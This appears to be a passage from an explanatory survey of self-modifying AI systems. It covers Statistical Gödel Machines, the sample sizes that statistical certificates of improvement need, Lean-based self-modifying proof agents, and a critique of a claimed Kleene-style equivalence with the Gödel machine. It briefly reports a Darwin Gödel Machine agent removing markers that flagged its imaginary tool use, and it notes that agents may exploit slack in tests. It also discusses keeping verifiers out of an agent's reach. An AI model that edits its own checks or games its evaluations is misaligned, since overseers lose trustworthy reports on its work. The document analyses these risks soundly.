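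In a preliminary experiment, hyperagents could rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which initially chose at random. In every run, they soon wrote a version of a standard method that adds a bonus for agents with few children. Their average test score across paper review and robot rewards was 0.491, compared with 0.428 when parents were always chosen at random and 0.532 with the hand-written rule. None of these differences is significant. Their more elaborate rules were also sensitive to their settings, and no run reliably produced a rule better than the hand-written one.

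A run of 100 iterations uses about 84 million tokens, including testing. Progress levels off within a few hundred iterations, and Zhang and colleagues think this may be because the tasks and scoring are fixed. They do not claim to have shown improvement that speeds up or continues without limit.

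## Statistical and formal guarantees for self-modification

The systems that replaced proof with testing have no limit on how often they adopt a useless or harmful change. A Gödel machine's proofs would provide such a limit if its axioms were true, but nobody appears to have proved a target theorem for a working system. Researchers have since looked for guarantees between these extremes. A statistical test can keep the probability of a mistake below a chosen level. A formal proof can establish a narrower property than benefit, for example that a rewritten program still gives the same answers.

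### A certificate in place of a proof

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical certificate. In a Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM), a language model or any other method can propose changes and try them out on development data. A change takes effect only if it passes a separate confirmation:

1. The system freezes the candidate, the current version (the incumbent), the scoring rule and the test it will use.
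2. It reserves part of a fixed error allowance for this attempt.
3. It runs both versions on freshly drawn tasks and records the difference in score on each task.
4. It installs the candidate if the test rules out, at the reserved error level, that the candidate is no better. Otherwise it keeps the incumbent.

Let α_k be the error level for attempt k and δ the total error allowance. Suppose the test at attempt k has probability at most α_k of accepting a candidate that is no better than the current system, whatever happened in earlier attempts, and the levels add up to at most δ. Then the probability that the system ever accepts such a candidate is at most δ. The proof uses only the union bound, the fact that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities.

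A suitable schedule for an unlimited number of attempts is α_k = δ/(k(k + 1)). With δ = 5%, the first attempt gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. Failed attempts use up their share too. If the scoring rule and the source of the tasks never change, the probability that every accepted change is a real improvement is at least 95%.

The guarantee depends on two conditions that earlier systems violated. First, the candidate must not depend on the confirmation tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) used the same tasks to guide its search and to report its results. Second, no change may alter the code that runs the tests and tracks the allowance, so an SGM cannot rewrite its verifier, whereas a Gödel machine can rewrite its own proof checker. The DGM agent that removed the markers for imaginary tool use broke this second condition.

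The certificate is also much weaker than a target theorem because it compares the expected scores of two versions, not the consequences of adopting each one. A rewrite that raised an agent's coding score but destroyed its ability to modify itself would pass. The theorem doesn't guarantee progress either, since a system that rejects every proposal satisfies it.

### The price of two percentage points

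Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple certificate. It limits how far the average of n independent, bounded observations is likely to stray from its expected value. Differences in score lie between −1 and 1, so except with probability α, the true gain is at least

observed gain − √(2·ln(1/α)/n).

The system can accept the candidate if this number is positive. Accepting an observed gain g at error level α therefore requires more than 2·ln(1/α)/g² tasks. For a gain of 2 percentage points and an error level of 0.001, this is 2 · 6.91/0.0004, or about 35,000 tasks. With 200 tasks, the system can accept only gains above about 26 points. The DGM's improvement from 20% to 50% over an entire run would just qualify if its 200 tasks had been fresh, but few single rewrites gain nearly that much.

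Even 35,000 tasks are not enough to reliably accept a true gain of 2 points, because the observed gain will fall below 2 points about half the time. Wu and colleagues' formula guarantees a 90% chance of acceptance with about 86,000 tasks. The DGM's cost was about $350 for 60 SWE-bench tasks. At that rate, running just the candidate on 35,000 tasks would cost about $200,000. SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks.

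Hoeffding's inequality requires so much evidence because it allows for two versions that get opposite results on nearly every task. In practice, the incumbent agent and a slightly modified candidate mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks. An exact paired test ignores the tasks where their results match. It counts the tasks where only the candidate succeeds and those where only the incumbent does, then checks whether a fair coin could plausibly produce such a lopsided split.

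Suppose the candidate alone solves 6% of the tasks and the incumbent alone solves 4%. On 2,500 tasks, the candidate wins 150 times and loses 100 times. A fair coin gives at least 150 heads in 250 tosses with probability just under 0.001, so 2,500 tasks can certify the same 2-point gain. With 200 tasks, 18 wins and 2 losses are enough, which is a gain of 8 points instead of 26. This advantage disappears if the two versions often disagree.

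A sequential test can save more evaluations by stopping early. Wu and colleagues describe one in terms of betting. The test starts with one unit of money and bets a fixed fraction λ of the current amount on the candidate in each task. A win multiplies the money by 1 + λ, a loss multiplies it by 1 − λ, and a tie leaves it unchanged. If the candidate is no better, the money does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 0.001, the system can therefore check the result after every task and accept the candidate once the money reaches 1,000.

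With λ = 0.2, this takes about 3,400 tasks on average in the example. The paired test with a fixed number of tasks would need about 4,800 for a 90% chance of success. If the candidate won 12% of the tasks and lost 2%, the betting test would need about 400. But a badly chosen stake can make it miss small improvements. If every task is a win or a loss, capital bet at a stake of 0.2 grows on average only when the gain exceeds about 10 points.

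When many attempts share the allowance, the number of tasks each one needs can grow slowly, depending on how the allowance is divided. By Hoeffding's inequality, certifying a 2-point gain takes about 18,000 tasks on the first attempt and 84,000 on the thousandth. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) instead halves the error level with every attempt, which also keeps the total below δ, but the thousandth attempt would then take about 3.5 million tasks.

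If every attempt has the same limited number of tasks, a system can eventually stop accepting changes. Wu and colleagues prove that a system with at most N win-or-loss observations per attempt accepts, on average, no more than 2^N·δ changes, even if it runs forever. For N = 512 and δ = 5%, that limit is above 10^152, which they concede is useless for predicting when improvement will stop.

### Fewer errors, and fewer improvements

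The experiments in the latest version of the paper are small. In one, the system chooses how many intervals to use in a method for approximating integrals. Its score is the fraction of 36 integrals that it approximates to within 0.001. Wu and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations of 40 rounds each. Before any confirmation, a quick screening compared the two settings on eight randomly drawn integrals.

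| Rule for accepting changes | Runs with a false acceptance | Final score | Paired tests per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| A 5% error level for every change | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| SGM, 5% for the whole run | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Confirmation prevented the errors, but the shared allowance only added overhead. With a tolerance of 0.0001, even screening alone made no errors and reached the same final score as the SGM.

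Simulations with artificial gains and losses show a clearer trade-off. The SGM made a false acceptance in at most 0.2% of runs, compared with 3–4% when each change was tested at its own 5% level. Nearly all the false acceptances it avoided were of changes with no effect, which do little damage. But it also rejected more improvements. When the largest available gain was 0.10, the SGM accepted 0.32 useful changes per run instead of 1.30, and its final score was about a quarter as high. The test's unsuitable stake of 0.2 caused part of this shortfall.

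The only experiment with a learning system trained an image classifier. The first proposal was to continue training with a lower learning rate. On 25,000 random draws from a pool of 49,968 images, the new version alone was correct 3,941 times and the old version alone 954 times, so the system installed the new version. The next proposal had gained 0.43 percentage points on the development images, but in confirmation it alone was correct 401 times and the current version alone 405 times, so the system rejected it. Results on a separate set of 12,804 images were consistent with both decisions, with a gain of 12 percentage points for the accepted version and 0.04 for the rejected one.

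This run shows that the procedure works, but it did not need statistics. The certificate covers only the pool, and the classifiers always give the same answer to the same image, so running both versions once on every image in the pool would have given the exact difference, probably in less than two minutes. Certificates are more useful when an agent's results vary between attempts or when new tasks keep arriving.

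Wu and colleagues no longer count the learning results from their earlier work as certified. On the CIFAR-10 image data set, for example, 30 pairs of training runs showed an average gain of 2.2 percentage points, but the lower bound on the true gain was −66 points. The gain may have been real, but 30 pairs were far too few for the test to certify it.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) applies the SGM's error allowance to a language-model agent that keeps its model weights frozen but edits its own settings, such as its step budget and the strategy advice in its prompt. Sengupta does not claim to prove the whole system safe. The agent may learn to exploit any slack the tests leave, and an accepted edit can change the kind of tasks the agent meets next.

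An agent that changes how it learns can lose the standard guarantee of learning theory, that with enough examples a learner probably comes close to the best rule available to it. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) shows that the agent keeps this guarantee only if the set of rules it can reach by modifying itself has bounded capacity. Capacity measures how many different patterns the rules can fit. An agent that can enlarge this set without limit can fit any finite data set, even one with random labels, so a good fit is no longer evidence of learning. The paper therefore proposes a cap on capacity as well as a minimum gain on validation data. The SGM's test is valid without the cap because it evaluates one frozen candidate on data that was not used to choose it.

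### Proofs as the task

Formal proof is again used in self-improving agents, but in a different role from the one it has in a Gödel machine. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) adapts the Hyperagents design to proving theorems in Lean, a language for proofs that a small program called the kernel checks. The agents can rewrite their prompts, their tools and how they work on a proof. A fixed program that they cannot alter rechecks every proof before it counts, and rejects any that changes the theorem or leaves a gap.

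The benchmark becomes harder as the agents improve. It starts with 76 tasks, mostly easy lemmas and competition problems. After a generation in which the best agent solved more than 30% of the tasks, new tasks replace up to six that every agent solved. Once the best agent solves at least 70% of the current difficulty level, the new tasks come from the next level.

After 15 generations, the score on 244 separate competition problems had risen from 12.7% to 45.1%. The best agent from a run with an unchanging benchmark reached 32.0%. This comparison favours the changing benchmark, because Li and colleagues tested nine agents from the run that used it and only two from the other. They ran each version once. The most successful agents wrote a complete proof, read Lean's error messages and tried again. Many of their new tools only checked whether the lemmas the agents were trying to use existed.

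Lean guarantees that every proof counted in an agent's score is correct, but not that a rewrite improves the agent. The agent tested from generation 9 scored 11.9%, slightly below the original. Li and colleagues chose parents by their scores on the current benchmark, as the DGM does, so the evidence that the agents improved is statistical. If the 244 problems are a random sample, Hoeffding's inequality certifies gains above about 27 percentage points, with a total error probability of 0.001 across the nine agents. The total gain of 32 points exceeds this threshold, but the 13-point lead over the result with the unchanging benchmark would not.

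### What proof search can do in 2026

Finding proofs about programs has become much easier. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan et al., 2026) describes EasyProver, which is built around Anthropic's Fable 5 model without further training. Its agent tries several approaches at once and can hand parts of a proof to other agents, more than 300 of them in the hardest cases.

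One of their tests, NTP4VC, consists of 600 conditions that arise when engineers verify industrial software. EasyProver proved 588 and refuted 9. In the benchmark's original Lean tests, no prover proved more than 3%. EasyProver also settled all 189 tasks in VERINA, another collection of verification problems.

Ganguly and colleagues then made a harder test, AEGIS, by automatically translating Rust programs into Lean. Proofs about these programs depend on details that a mathematician would ignore, such as whether a sum fits into 32 bits. EasyProver proved 1,054 of 2,000 statements (52.7%), with a 30-minute limit for each. It proved 84% of statements about special cases but only 31% of those that specified a program's behaviour as an explicit contract. The programs were solutions to programming puzzles, much smaller than a coding agent.

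For a Gödel machine, this is a large improvement over blind enumeration, where the search time doubles with every extra bit of proof. The machine could use such a prover to show that a faster subroutine gives the same results as the old one. The prover might fail to find a proof, but a correct kernel would reject any invalid one. The guarantee still depends on the axioms and on whether the formal statement captures what the user wants. For a translated program, it also depends on whether the translation is correct, which Ganguly and colleagues checked only with tests.

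### Why a benefit is harder to prove

A proof that a change will raise an agent's success has to cover more than the changed code. A prover could show that the text-replacement tool written by one of the DGM's agents always halts and changes only the text it is meant to replace. But whether the agent then repairs more software depends on how the language model uses the tool and which faults it has to repair.

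A language model with fixed weights is a program, so it is possible in principle to prove things about its behaviour. But the network itself is the shortest known formal description of how it will respond to a new prompt. A model with 100 billion weights carries out about 2·10^11 arithmetic operations for each token, so an attempt of 100,000 tokens takes about 2·10^16. A proof that followed the calculation step by step would take at least as much work as running the model.

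Such a proof would also be pointless for a deterministic agent and a fixed set of tasks, because running both versions shows which one solves more. The interesting claim is about tasks the agent has not met. Proving it requires axioms about where those tasks come from and a general fact about the network that makes it unnecessary to simulate every case. Neither is available for a coding agent. Wu and colleagues similarly write that formal reasoning can handle uncertainty, but that the model and the proof are hard to obtain in practice.

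Formal proof can still complement statistical testing. The SGM's theorem assumes that the code for drawing tasks, applying the test and recording the allowance is correct. This code is ordinary software with an exact specification, so a prover like EasyProver could plausibly verify much of it. The system would still need statistical tests to judge whether a candidate is better.

### A claimed equivalence with the Gödel machine

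*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) claims to recover the Gödel machine's full guarantee. (The first author is Jiang Zhang, not the DGM's Jenny Zhang.) It starts from Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem. For any computable transformation f of programs, there is a program e that behaves exactly like f(e). If f turns a program into a simulation of that program, then e simulates itself.

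Jiang Zhang and colleagues choose an f that simulates a program for at most T steps, evaluates the record of the simulation and outputs a modified program. Kleene's theorem then gives a program that does all this to its own text. They conjecture that a system can keep modifying itself without outside help only if it starts with this ability, which they call the introspection threshold. They see no evidence that current language models have reached it, partly because the models cannot read all their own weights.

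To connect this program with the Gödel machine, they replace the program's evaluator with a checker that accepts only a valid proof of Schmidhuber's target theorem, replace its modifier with his proof searcher, and add his axioms and utility function. They then argue that the result makes the same rewrites as a Gödel machine, in the same order. In their proof, they call the two conditions for accepting a rewrite "definitionally equal". This is correct, but only because they gave their program the Gödel machine's condition. At most, the argument shows that a Gödel machine can be written in Kleene's form. It does not extend the optimality theorem to a program that accepts rewrites based on a benchmark score or a language model's evaluation.

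Even this limited equivalence has a gap. A Gödel machine receives inputs while it runs, but the paper's simulator depends only on the program's text, so it has no access to what a robot's camera will show 500 steps later. The proof assumes that both machines receive the same inputs and produce the same outputs. If the program does act during the simulation and a rewrite takes effect at step 300 of 1,000, the construction discards the remaining 700 steps, but a robot cannot undo the movements it made in them. Simulating one step at a time would avoid this problem, but the paper claims the result for any number of steps.

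Simulation also takes longer than running a program directly. The paper's definition of equivalence doesn't account for this delay, but Schmidhuber's utility function counts every step. A target theorem can therefore be true of a machine that runs directly and false of the same machine inside a simulator, for example if the task is to reach a shop before it closes and the simulated machine arrives too late.

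The optimality claim also relies on Schmidhuber's assumption that consistent axioms are enough, but the axioms must be sound as well. The paper's appendix concludes that every rewrite is globally optimal for any simulation length, while the discussion states that an introspective self-improver "inevitably forfeits global optimality". The discussion may refer to the version without proofs, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

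According to another theorem in the paper, an introspective program can turn itself into any program, but the proof establishes only that, for any target program, some modifier leads to it. The proof uses a new modifier that lists all possible texts until it reaches the desired one. Under the paper's definitions, however, each program has exactly one successor, determined by its own modifier, so a program whose modifier returns its input unchanged will never become anything else.

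Jiang Zhang and colleagues conclude from the stronger claim that no safety rule inside a program's own code is secure, and that only something outside the program's reach can enforce one. The weaker result still supports enforcing safety rules from outside the program when nobody can confirm that the modifier is trustworthy. The SGM follows the same principle by ensuring that no change can alter its verifier.
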